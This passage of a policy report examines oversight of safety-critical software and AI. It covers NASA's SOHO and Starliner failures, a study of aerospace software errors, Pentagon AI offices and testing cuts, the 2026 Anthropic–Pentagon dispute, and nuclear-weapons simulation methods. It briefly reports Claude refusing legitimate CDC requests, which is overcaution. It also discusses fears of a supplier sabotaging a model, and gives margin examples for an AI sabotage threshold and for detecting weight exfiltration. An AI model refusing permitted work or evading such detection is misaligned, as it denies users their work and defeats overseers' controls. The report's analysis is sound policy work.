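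NASA and ESA, which ran SOHO together, also reduced its supervision. NASA's plan called for an operations director to give the flight team technical direction, but by 1998 the person in that job spent less than 10 percent of their time on it. ESA remained responsible for the spacecraft's safety but had only enough staff for routine work.

It is hard to tell how much of the damage came from insight itself and how much from doing it cheaply. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* reported an estimate that the failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30 percent. An agency that bought a frontier AI model would start out closer to insight than oversight, and might have even less to inspect than NASA did.

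### Starliner's first flight

Two decades later, NASA relied on insight for crewed spacecraft. In 2014 it gave Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts to develop capsules that would take astronauts to the space station. The companies would own the capsules, and NASA would certify them. Boeing launched its capsule, Starliner, without a crew on 20 December 2019.

Starliner was supposed to set its clock from the Atlas V rocket's during the final countdown. It took the time too early, which left its clock wrong by about 11 hours. After separating from the rocket, the capsule acted as though it were in a different phase of the flight. It fired its small thrusters heavily and missed the burn meant to put it into its planned orbit. Controllers had trouble getting commands through, and by the time they took over, Starliner had used too much fuel to reach the station.

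While the spacecraft was still in orbit, Boeing's engineers searched the code for other problems and found a worse one. Before re-entry, the crew capsule separates from a service module, which then fires its thrusters to move away. The software had the wrong map of which valves controlled which thrusters, so the module could have hit the capsule. Boeing corrected the software a few hours before the landing on 22 December.

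Gaps in testing left both defects undetected. Boeing had simulated the mission in pieces rather than in a single run from launch to docking, which would have taken more than a day. Its joint test with the rocket's manufacturer stopped when the capsule separated, just before the wrong time would have mattered. Boeing used a software emulator of the service module because engineers needed the real hardware for another test. Ariane 5's testers had similarly used software simulations in place of its inertial units.

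A joint NASA and Boeing review eventually produced 80 recommendations. Boeing was to run complete simulations before each flight with as much real hardware as possible, and to improve its reviews of requirements and code. Boeing also rechecked about a million lines of software. In February 2020 Doug Loverro, then head of human spaceflight at NASA, conceded that the agency's oversight had been "insufficient". Steve Stich, who managed the program, later suggested that NASA had paid more attention to SpaceX because SpaceX's methods were less familiar. Boeing repeated the uncrewed flight in May 2022, and the spacecraft reached the station.

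### Starliner's crewed flight

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew to the International Space Station on the Starliner capsule in June 2024. Helium, which pushes propellant to the thrusters, leaked from several places. As the capsule approached the station, five of its 28 maneuvering thrusters stopped working, and for a short time it could not fully control its movement. The crew and controllers got four of the five working again and docked. NASA brought Starliner home empty that September. The astronauts had expected to stay about a week but returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

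NASA published its investigators' findings in February 2026. On the hardware side, the investigators described thruster failures, helium leaks and gaps in the tests meant to show that the propulsion system could handle a real flight. Ground tests in 2024 had suggested that heat made seals inside the thrusters swell and restrict the flow of propellant. Several thrusters sat close together in the same housings, so one heat source could disable more than one. Engineers had not yet established the full technical cause when NASA released the findings.

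The management findings were harsher. Thrusters had also failed on the 2019 and 2022 flights, and the earlier investigations had often ended once the immediate problem was fixed or accepted as unexplained. This resembles the normalization of deviance that preceded the Challenger accident. The investigators also faulted NASA's light supervision of the contract and the breakdown of trust between some of the people deciding how to bring the crew home. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said that the agency's wish to have two companies able to carry crews had influenced its engineering decisions. He reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category, which the agency had not assigned to it at the time.

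Boeing seems to have fixed the 2019 software errors that embarrassed it, since they did not recur, but a propulsion problem from the same flight was still there when the spacecraft carried a crew. NASA's level of insight into its contractors' work cannot alone explain this, because SpaceX worked in the same program and has carried crews to the station since 2020.

### NASA's study of 55 incidents

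A few famous accidents may not be typical. Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, led a broader study, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, of 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly. Two NASA teams spent two years collecting the incidents from mission archives, accident reports, books and reliable websites, then answered the same questions about each one.

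| Question | Share answering yes |
|---|---|
| Did the software produce wrong output, as opposed to none? | 85% |
| Could extra code have prevented the incident? | 40% |
| Was it an ordinary programming error? | 18% |
| Was the cause something nobody could reasonably have known? | 16% |
| Would restarting the computer have solved the problem? | 7% |

The abstract puts ordinary programming errors at 16 percent of incidents, but the study's list marks ten of the 55, or 18 percent. The category covers slips such as a mistyped character and errors in how programs share a computer's time or memory. Four of the ten were outside aerospace, involving two medical devices, a power grid and Amazon's cloud service. Among the 49 aerospace incidents, the share is about 12 percent.

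The classifications depend on the teams' judgment, and some are debatable. Prokop lists Ariane 5 and Milstar as programming errors but not the Climate Orbiter, although its developers left out a conversion factor. Reclassifying these cases would not change the overall share much. It would be 15 percent if Ariane 5 and Milstar were excluded and 20 percent if all three were counted.

The bigger limitation is that the study includes only errors that were not caught before flight. Ordinary programming errors may be rare in it because testing removes most of them. ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996), for example, mentions thousands of corrections during Ariane 5's tests and reviews. The study therefore cannot show that programming errors matter less than missing requirements, only that they cause a small share of the incidents that still occur. Prokop also left root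 causes for later research, so the study does not show which incidents began with a rushed schedule or a skipped review.

### Hardware habits or neglect

Leveson blames many of these losses partly on habits that engineers developed for hardware. Ariane 5's shutdown rule is her strongest example, because the engineers followed the habit exactly and lost the rocket as a result. After the Polar Lander crashed, JPL listed what could go wrong at each stage of a landing. The list included specific hardware dangers, such as a ruptured propellant line, but for software it repeated one entry at every stage, "Flight software fails to execute properly". Leveson points out that an entry such as "software shuts down the engines too early" would have shown engineers what to prevent.

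However, testing the system that will fly, in the conditions it will meet, is also an old aerospace practice. All five projects failed to do this, as did Boeing in 2019. Leveson warns that after an accident it is always easy to think of a test that would have caught the error, and hard to prove that anyone would have chosen it beforehand. That objection is weaker when the team had already chosen the test. Ariane 5's engineers planned to use real inertial units in their simulations and then decided against it, and the Polar Lander's team never repeated the tests that wiring errors had invalidated.

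NASA's later record on Mars also suggests that neglect contributed to the 1999 failures. NASA spent more on testing and supervision after that year, and all six of its Mars landings since then have succeeded. One of them, Phoenix in 2008, used a lander built by the same contractor as the Polar Lander, with nearly the same design. Its engineers tested the design much more thoroughly and fixed several serious flaws. Six landings is a small number, though, and NASA's engineers also had the lessons of the two failures.

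The two explanations overlap, because people skip tests when they believe a part is already proven. Ariane 5's team regarded the inertial units as fully qualified, the Air Force thought Centaur's software was mature, and managers accepted that the Climate Orbiter's software was "just like" the Mars Global Surveyor's. Engineers can reasonably expect a valve that worked on one rocket to work on a similar one, but software may fail on the next rocket because it receives numbers it has never had to handle. Applying the hardware habit to software encouraged engineers to neglect tests it needed. I put more weight on neglect, because in at least four of the five cases a check that engineers already knew how to do would probably have prevented the loss.

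To find out whether software losses come from neglected rules or inadequate ones, researchers would have to study missions that succeeded as well as missions that failed. Reviewers could score how closely the project behind each spacecraft that NASA, ESA and the Air Force launched over twenty years followed its own rules on testing, review and supervision, without knowing how the mission ended. If the losses clustered among projects that had skipped steps, neglect would be the main cause, and an agency could prevent most such losses with enough staff and the authority to enforce its rules. If projects that had followed every rule lost spacecraft to software about as often, the rules themselves would be inadequate, and following them more strictly would not help. The hardest part would be hiding the outcomes from reviewers, because most spacecraft engineers already know which missions failed.

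## Defence AI offices and independent testing under pressure for speed

In 1983 DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, began a ten-year program called Strategic Computing. Japan had recently announced a national effort to build intelligent computers, and DARPA wanted to build them first. Its managers scheduled a chain of breakthroughs in chips, parallel computers and AI software that would lead to a driverless vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. DARPA spent about $1 billion. The program helped produce faster parallel computers and better speech recognition, but none of the three products became standard equipment. Because so little of it reached the troops, Strategic Computing is better evidence about the danger of scheduling breakthroughs than about whether the department maintains its own checks under time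 pressure. The department's AI work since 2017 is a better test of those checks, because people in the field use the results.

### Maven, the Joint AI Center and the CDAO

Project Maven began in April 2017, when American drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more video than analysts could watch. A small Pentagon team hired companies to train software that picks out vehicles and people, and troops were using the first version by December. Google, one of those companies, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested. Palantir now supplies Maven's main product, a targeting and planning system.

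Maven's software reached the field long before it was accurate. In 2024 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, one of its heaviest users, estimated that soldiers recognized a tank correctly 84 percent of the time and the software about 60 percent. In snow, the software's accuracy fell below 30 percent. The corps could tolerate this because it used the software for a fast first look and left decisions to people, but such low accuracy would be unacceptable in a weapon that fired by itself.

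In June 2018 the department created the Joint AI Center to spread AI through the rest of the military. Its first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, had run Maven. The center started with projects such as predicting when helicopter parts would fail, then shifted to giving the armed services shared data, software tools and help with testing. It relied on other offices to sign its contracts until Congress let it award up to $75 million a year itself.

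In 2022 the department merged the center with several other data and software offices to form the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). In July 2025 the CDAO made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The table compares the three AI offices with the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose staff check the military's real-user tests of new weapons.

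| Office | Could it build? | Could it buy? | Could it stop another office's system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven (from 2017) | Yes, with contractors | Yes, mostly through other offices' contracts | No |
| Joint AI Center (2018–2022) | Yes, mainly pilot projects and shared tools | Yes, with its own authority from 2021 | No |
| CDAO (from 2022) | Yes | Yes | No, but it controls what runs on its own platforms |
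| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (from 1983) | No | No | It can reject a major program's test plan, but others decide whether to buy |

None of the AI offices could stop an Army or Navy program that it thought unsafe. For weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, a 2023 directive required a small group of senior officials to approve most programs before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary could waive the review if the military need was urgent.

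In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO, which buys AI, from the deputy secretary to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael also oversees the office that checks how well contractors and program managers test AI during development. Putting both offices under one official could speed up repairs, because the tester who finds a fault and the manager who has to fix it share a boss. But that boss is also under orders to field AI quickly, and can overrule the tester.

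### The guidebook on testing AI

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing, done before operational testing while engineers are still working on a design. It treats older AI programs, which follow human-written rules, as "just software" that ordinary methods can test. For many learned components, the department says traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible".

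It gives several reasons, illustrated here with software that finds tanks in drone video. The software's answers are hard to predict in practice, and a small change in the picture, such as a new shadow, can change them. Engineers often cannot tell why the software gave a particular answer. A vision model may contain hundreds of millions of numbers with no obvious meaning, so testers cannot check them as they would check conditions written by a programmer. The model's behavior also depends on its training pictures, and if few of those showed snow, it may fail in winter. Developers also keep changing the model. A good result on one test range is therefore weak evidence of how the next version will perform elsewhere.

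The guidebook's first remedy is to bring testers in early, when developers are choosing data and trying out designs. Testers should also help write the requirements, so that each one can be tested. For example, they could check a requirement to miss no more than one tank in twenty, in daylight and at a stated distance, but not one that says only "recognizes tanks reliably". The department also recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software obeys a stated rule.

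The last remedy is to test how a unit will use the system. Software that misses four tanks in ten may help an analyst who also watches the video but endanger one who has stopped watching. Testers therefore have to study how much people trust the software and whether that trust matches its performance. This is a sound extension of ordinary validation and suits Maven well.

The guidebook has two large gaps as a check on frontier AI. The department left the special problems of testing generative AI for later editions. Guidance of this type is also generally optional, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), so a program manager under pressure can skip it without breaking a rule.

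### GenAI.mil and the January 2026 order

In December 2025, ten months after publishing the guidebook, the department launched GenAI.mil, a website that gave its whole workforce generative AI for unclassified work. The site started with a version of Google's Gemini and later added other companies' models. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth followed the launch with a memorandum on AI strategy on 9 January 2026. He told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than using AI whose behavior did not perfectly match its users' intentions. Officials were to make new commercial models available within 30 days of public release and to treat a company's ability to meet that deadline as a main criterion in choosing models. A new board could waive requirements not set by law, and Hegseth named testing among the processes slowing the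 department down.

Whether 30 days is long enough depends on how the system will be used. To be 95 percent confident that a system makes a dangerous error less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 realistic trials without a dangerous error, because a system that made one in every 1,000 uses on average would complete 3,000 trials without one only about 5 percent of the time. A computer can put 3,000 written questions to a chatbot in an afternoon, but testers running a field exercise with real vehicles might complete only 100 trials a day, which would take all 30 days even if nothing went wrong.

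The memorandum and the guidebook are partly compatible. The guidebook also favors short, repeated rounds of testing over one large test at the end, and testers who had followed a model from the start could approve it quickly. But a company such as Google trains its models itself, and the department's testers may first see one when it is nearly finished. The department could require early access for its testers in its contracts, but Hegseth's memorandum rewarded fast delivery instead.

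In November 2025 Hegseth had also ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements for weapons in general.

### Half the staff

Congress created the operational testing office in 1983 because many lawmakers suspected that the armed services were testing their own weapons too leniently. Its director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. By law, a major program cannot go into full production until the director has reported on its tests.

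In an early case, the office's testing helped stop an urgent program. The Army wanted the Sergeant York, a computer-aimed gun, to protect its tanks from Soviet helicopters, and started production while the gun was still in development. In 1985 the office reported that the gun had performed poorly in realistic tests, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it. The government had already spent about $1.8 billion on the gun. The tests worked as a check because Weinberger was willing to act on them.

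On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its staff. It went from 94 people to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes the effects a year later. The office was overseeing tests for 173 weapon programs in 2025, which is fewer than two per person before the cut and nearly four after it. The real load is heavier because some staff do administrative work. The officers who follow individual weapons told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

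The work also became harder because a stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the office lost some of the secure rooms where its staff handle classified information. The officers also worried that the armed services might put weapons on the middle tier, a faster purchasing track that is growing, to avoid some kinds of testing.

The evidence of harm is still indirect. The officers have an interest in a larger office, and a flawed weapon that gets through testing may not fail for years. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, which gives some support to Hegseth's view that parts of the office were redundant. But GAO also concluded that the cuts had limited how widely and deeply the office could check weapons. The department made the cuts before studying the workload, and in June 2026 the office was still analyzing, at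 Congress's request, whether it had enough people.

### Thirteen AI purchases

The department could make up for thinner testing by learning from each purchase. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO checked whether four agencies were doing this. It studied 13 AI purchases in depth, four each at the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. It also reviewed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025.

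In some cases, companies offered AI to an agency that had not written requirements for it. An agency that buys this way has no specification of its own to check the product against. Some agencies bought AI as a finished product, but officials said they also bought it as a service, with the company continuing to supply the AI and its results. GAO's audit also responded to worries in Congress that a model's performance can get worse over time. An agency that tests only at delivery can miss this decline.

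None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases. In April 2025, the White House budget office had told agencies to share such lessons through an online library. Officials at all four said they were not ready to, because their own policies did not require anyone to collect the lessons. GAO's examples of what they were missing include contract terms on testing and data rights. All four agreed to change their policies.

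GAO chose the 13 cases for variety, so they cannot show how common any problem is. Poor record-keeping also does not mean that any of the purchases was unsafe. Still, the Shuttle's flight software team became reliable largely by asking, after every error, which step should have caught it, and an agency can't do that if it doesn't write its lessons down.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Companies can also set their own limits on how the military uses their AI. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a mostly undisputed account of what followed.

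Claude Gov, the version for national security users, came with looser terms than the commercial one. The department could use it to analyze foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". These limits were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce, and it could not see what the department typed into the model. The department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the limits in place.

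In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain and cut it off from the department and its contractors. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. That would have treated the company as essential to national security, which conflicted with labelling it a risk.

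Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic's case was partly about reliability. Amodei told the department that the limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal decisions because the consequences of a mistake were so grave. He thought existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He also accepted that the department, not a company, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

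The department's case was about control. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never have a veto over the military. Michael wrote that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during an operation, and objected that officials would have had to call the company for an exception to its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports the administration, argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

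Some of the department's worries are reasonable. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude made for the general public refused some legitimate requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a commander could not wait for a fix during a battle.

The claim that Anthropic could sabotage Claude is weaker. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access or change a model once the department has installed it. The department and cloud companies also tested each new Claude model without Anthropic's supervision before approving it for operations. The government did not explain in its record why those tests would miss a hidden fault.

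Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in the California case, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. The law in that case covers an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. She noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department also conceded procedural errors.

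On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department under the other law, from 2018. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains, the majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails, whatever their motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the judges reasoned that the department cannot keep using an old version forever. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant the law to cover deceptive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms.

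Both decisions were in effect at last report. The California ruling blocks the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and the first designation, while the second designation still keeps Claude out of the department's own supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. That request was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018.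 The government's appeal in the California case was unresolved in October.

Judge Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier, so the lawsuits are about how far it can go in penalizing the one it rejected. For safety, that question matters less than the safeguards that remain once a supplier's limits are gone, which are the law and the department's own tests and reviews. These safeguards now matter more, but the department has cut the staff who oversee the tests.

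The dispute also shows how the department followed its own procedures in a hurry. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the clearance, but its case for calling the company a threat rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael. He wrote it three days after Hegseth announced the designation and one day before Hegseth signed it. The department's rules require its intelligence chief to assess the risk before such a decision, but Hegseth relied on an assessment by Michael, who had led the negotiations.

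### The cost of waiting

The department's best reply is that slow fielding also gets people killed. In February 2005, when roadside bombs were the leading killer of American troops in Iraq, Marine commanders there urgently asked for 1,169 mine-resistant trucks, whose V-shaped hulls deflect blasts from below. The Marine Corps did not act on most of the request, and large orders came only after Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the trucks his top priority in 2007. Gates believed that the trucks saved many lives. If he was right, troops died because of the delay.

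Weapons programs are generally slow. GAO's 2025 report estimates that 79 major programs will take about 12 years on average to produce a first working version, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. Commercial AI models go out of date within months, so a department that took even two years to test one would give its troops a model far behind what their opponents could buy.

Testing isn't necessarily what makes the department slow. GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine". Programs often start with unrealistic plans, and tests expose the problems, so testers get blamed for delays that began years earlier. Bureaucracy, rather than testing, had stalled the Marines' request. When the department finally hurried, it kept testing the trucks. Engineers set off explosives under sample vehicles before the largest orders, and tests continued while factories built more.

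The trucks also show why the benefits of speed need checking. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan later compared casualty records across Army units and found that replacing unarmored vehicles with moderately armored ones had saved lives. Replacing the moderately armored vehicles with much more expensive mine-resistant trucks had not clearly saved more. Gates and other analysts disagreed, and people still dispute what the hurry achieved, even with years of casualty data.

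According to the public record, the department has kept some checks under pressure and weakened others. It tested new Claude models before using them and published a frank guidebook on how hard such testing is. But it also halved the number of its independent testers, set a 30-day deadline for new models and made the rules easier to waive. Nobody has shown that these decisions have hurt anyone, which may be because they were harmless or because it is too early to tell.

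### Records that would settle it

Much of the evidence already exists inside the department. For each AI system in service, officials could list when the first unit received it, when independent testers first tried it, what they found, and whether that version is the one in use. If systems that were independently tested before fielding had far fewer serious faults in service and reached the troops only a few weeks later, skipping the test would not be worth the time saved. If they had just as many faults, the testing would be adding delay without making the systems more reliable.

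The 2025 staff cut also allows a comparison, because some weapon programs lost the officer who knew them best and others presumably did not. Auditors could count the serious shortcomings found after fielding in each group, before and after May 2025. They would have to account for managers having kept their best people on the most important weapons, which also tend to be the most complicated.

Incident records would need to count uses as well as failures, because ten misidentified vehicles in a hundred uses is a much higher failure rate than ten in a million. To measure delay, the department could record how long each urgent request from troops waits for money, contracts, paperwork and tests. If tests accounted for only a small part of the wait, cutting testers would do little to shorten it.

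The argument over Claude and lethal weapons is also partly about a factual question, which is how reliable the models are. The operational testing office could test Claude and its rivals in the kind of comparison the 18th Airborne Corps made, with soldiers as the benchmark and with snow, smoke and decoys. Neither court decided the case on reliability. Good results would have answered Amodei's main technical objection to autonomous weapons, but not his objection to surveillance.

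Secrecy is the main obstacle to these comparisons, since the systems whose mistakes do the most harm are often classified. But GAO's auditors used a classified list of more than 200 of the department's AI activities to choose the four defense purchases they studied. They could use the same list to make the comparisons and report the results to Congress without publishing the details.

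## National laboratories: from nuclear weapons codes to AI models

The Defense Department buys most of its AI, while the Energy Department's national laboratories have a longer record of writing their own software and running it on some of the world's fastest computers. Three of them, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, build the programs the government uses to judge whether its nuclear weapons still work. If any public body could build frontier AI and show that people can trust it, these laboratories would be strong candidates.

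### Judging warheads without tests

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. Until then, designers who doubted a warhead could test one underground in Nevada. The warheads have kept aging since, and engineers have had to replace parts. The Energy Department's weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), worried that small changes would add up until the warheads no longer resembled the designs that had passed their tests, according to the National Academies. The directors of the three weapons laboratories must still tell the energy secretary in writing every year whether the stockpile is safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume testing.

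Their answer depends heavily on simulation. In a modern warhead, ordinary explosives squeeze a plutonium core and set off a first nuclear explosion, the primary, which has to release enough energy to ignite a larger second stage. Scientists can study pieces of this process with lasers and with experiments too small to produce a nuclear explosion. Without nuclear tests, they can study the whole process only on a computer.

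In 1996 the Energy Department launched the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to build the computers and write the programs for this work. The goal was three-dimensional simulations with much better physics by 2004. By then the program had cost about $6 billion, according to *Lessons Learned from ASCI* (2004) by Douglass Post, a Los Alamos physicist who studied the program from the inside.

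ASCI paid for verification and validation from the start, but weapons scientists use these words a little differently from NASA's engineers. For them, verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking that the equations describe nature well enough. Programmers can verify a code by running it on a simple problem with an exact answer, or by checking that the simulation conserves energy. Validation requires experiments, and the department built large facilities partly to provide them, including the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore.

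The best way to validate a code is to predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it, according to Post and Votta's *Computational Science Demands a New Paradigm* (2005). People who already know the result can adjust the code until it agrees. Post and Votta report that even with ASCI funding, the code teams found detailed checking difficult.

Post and Votta also cited studies that found about seven faults per thousand lines in scientific programs, roughly 70 times the rate for the Shuttle's flight software. The comparison is loose because the Shuttle figure counts errors per thousand changed lines. But Post and Votta did not want research codes to follow the rules for software that could crash a plane, because scientists need to experiment with new methods.

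Los Alamos National Laboratory's *LANL ASCI Software Engineering Requirements* (2002) set three levels of rigor for software teams. Every team had to use version control, manage its requirements and rerun standard test problems to catch errors introduced by changes. Teams with stronger records or more important codes had to do more.

### Margins and uncertainties

In 2001 the laboratories began to express their confidence in a warhead with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. They break the explosion into steps and find the threshold each step has to pass. The margin, M, is the distance between the expected performance and the threshold. The uncertainty, U, is how far off the estimates of both might be. A ratio of M to U well above 1 is reassuring.

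The National Academies illustrates the method with a detonator. Suppose tests show the detonator needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and engineers design a circuit to supply 150, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts and the uncertainty is 15, so M/U = 50/15, or about 3.3. In the worst case, the detonator would need 105 volts and receive 140, which is still 35 more than it needs.

The laboratories assess a weapon's first stage, the primary, by comparing its energy with the minimum needed to ignite the second stage. But nobody can fire hundreds of primaries to measure how much they vary, so the estimates come from simulations that scientists have adjusted to match old tests.

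The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* judged the method sound but found its uncertainties hard to quantify. The codes left out some physical effects and modeled others crudely. The laboratories had not agreed whether "uncertainty" meant one standard deviation or two. That difference alone could give the same part a margin-to-uncertainty ratio of 3 at one laboratory and 1.5 at another. Experiments are the only way to measure how far the equations depart from nature, and when a new problem differs from past experiments, experts have to judge whether the old results still apply.

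The National Academies committee also used a hypothetical device with an estimated 90 percent chance of working to show why the source of uncertainty matters. If the risk comes from variations in manufacturing, one device in ten is bad, and using two raises the chance that at least one works to 99 percent. If the risk comes from scientists' ignorance about a material in every device, the devices either all work or all fail, so a second one doesn't help. Copies of one AI model are also exposed to this kind of common-cause failure because they have identical weights.

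Some critics think the laboratories rely too much on their codes. Scheber (2025), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defense think tank, calls the warhead community "overly dependent on computer simulation" and wants the laboratories to develop prototypes or new warheads so that younger designers can practice the full range of skills. NNSA had earlier proposed a warhead with larger margins, which would have made it easier to trust, but Congress refused to fund it for fiscal year 2008. The United States has not exploded a warhead in more than three decades, so nobody has directly tested whether the laboratories' assessments are right.

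### Six code projects

Post and a colleague, Richard Kendall, compared six ASCI code projects using detailed records from six years. The projects had nearly the same goals, so the differences in their outcomes are unusually informative. Post and Votta later summarized the results, using bird names to conceal the projects' identities.

| Project | Result by 2004 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Egret, Jabiru | Met every milestone | About five years' head start, good leaders and strong support |
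| Hawk, Kite | Missed their first milestones and succeeded later | Started in mid-1996 with unrealistic goals, which managers later revised |
| Finch | Abandoned | Underestimated the difficulty of combining three existing codes |
| Gull | Abandoned | Became an overambitious computer science project |

Two projects succeeded on time, two succeeded late and two failed. Post reported in earlier slides that two out of five met their first milestones, but a table in the same slides lists six ASCI codes, two of them successes.

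Los Alamos lost about $100 million on a project that involved a lot of computer science research and took more than half of the laboratory's code-development resources. The project was probably Blanca, whose developers, according to The Third Bit's *Two Studies of ASCI (and no, that's not a typo)* (2007), were so taken with fashionable programming techniques that they never delivered the science.

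The more common problem was the schedule, and Post showed how managers could have foreseen it. He converted the 184,000 lines of one Livermore code to about 4,800 function points, a standard measure of how much a program does. An industry rule of thumb estimates the months a project needs by raising its function points to the power of 0.47, which gives 54 months, or 4.5 years. Post multiplied this by 1.6 because weapons codes were harder than commercial software and the computers kept changing. He then added 1.5 years for hiring, security clearances and training, for a total of 8.7 years. The team missed its first milestone, which came due after about three years of work.

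Post concluded that a code of this kind took about eight years, but managers had asked for one in three and a half. They also changed the requirements six months before the deadline. When projects missed their milestones, managers at Livermore and Los Alamos blamed the code teams and sometimes punished them. Post was a laboratory scientist defending laboratory scientists, and he already knew the projects' histories when he made his estimates. Still, both projects that met their milestones had a long head start, and Hawk and Kite began to succeed once their goals became realistic.

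According to the study, the laboratories can build frontier software if they have years to do it, existing code to build on and stable goals. Post and Votta considered the overall success rate "more than adequate" because ASCI's managers had always planned to narrow the field to three or four codes. In language models, though, companies have the head start. A laboratory could gain that lead by taking over a failed company, as Schneier and Sanders propose, but only if the researchers stayed.

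### What takes the place of physics

Weapons scientists could defend their simulations because they knew much of the underlying physics and could check the results against data from more than a thousand American tests. They also knew what they needed to predict. Post described the requirements as "well known and fixed", since the laboratories had been modeling weapons for more than 50 years.

Nobody has equations that predict what a language model will tell a particular user from its weights. The nearest thing to a physical law is a scaling law, which describes how a model's error in predicting the next piece of text falls smoothly as developers use more computing power and data. Developers can train several small models, draw the curve and forecast the error of a much larger one. This helps them plan expensive training runs, but it doesn't show whether the finished model will lie about a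 mistake or help someone build a weapon.

AI developers can use test results from earlier models much as weapons designers use data from old nuclear tests, but the results carry over less well. A refurbished warhead differs from its tested ancestor in only some of its parts, while a model trained from scratch has entirely new weights. But AI developers can run the finished product as often as they like, which weapons designers have not done since 1992. Their difficulty is knowing which of the countless possible inputs to try.

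Someone could still calculate a margin for an AI model. Suppose experts think a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60 percent of the steps in a sabotage task, give or take 15 points. Testers find that the model completes 30 percent, give or take 5. The margin is 30 points and the uncertainty is 20, so the ratio is 1.5. But engineers found a detonator's threshold by firing detonators, whereas the 60 percent is an expert guess that nobody can safely check by experiment.

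The method works better for the systems around a model. Copying a one-terabyte file of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes at least 133 minutes. If security staff need 40 minutes, give or take 20, to notice the copying and cut the connection, the margin is 93 minutes and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is about 4.7. Engineers can measure both quantities with drills, although a thief might copy the file slowly enough that nobody notices.

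### AuroraGPT

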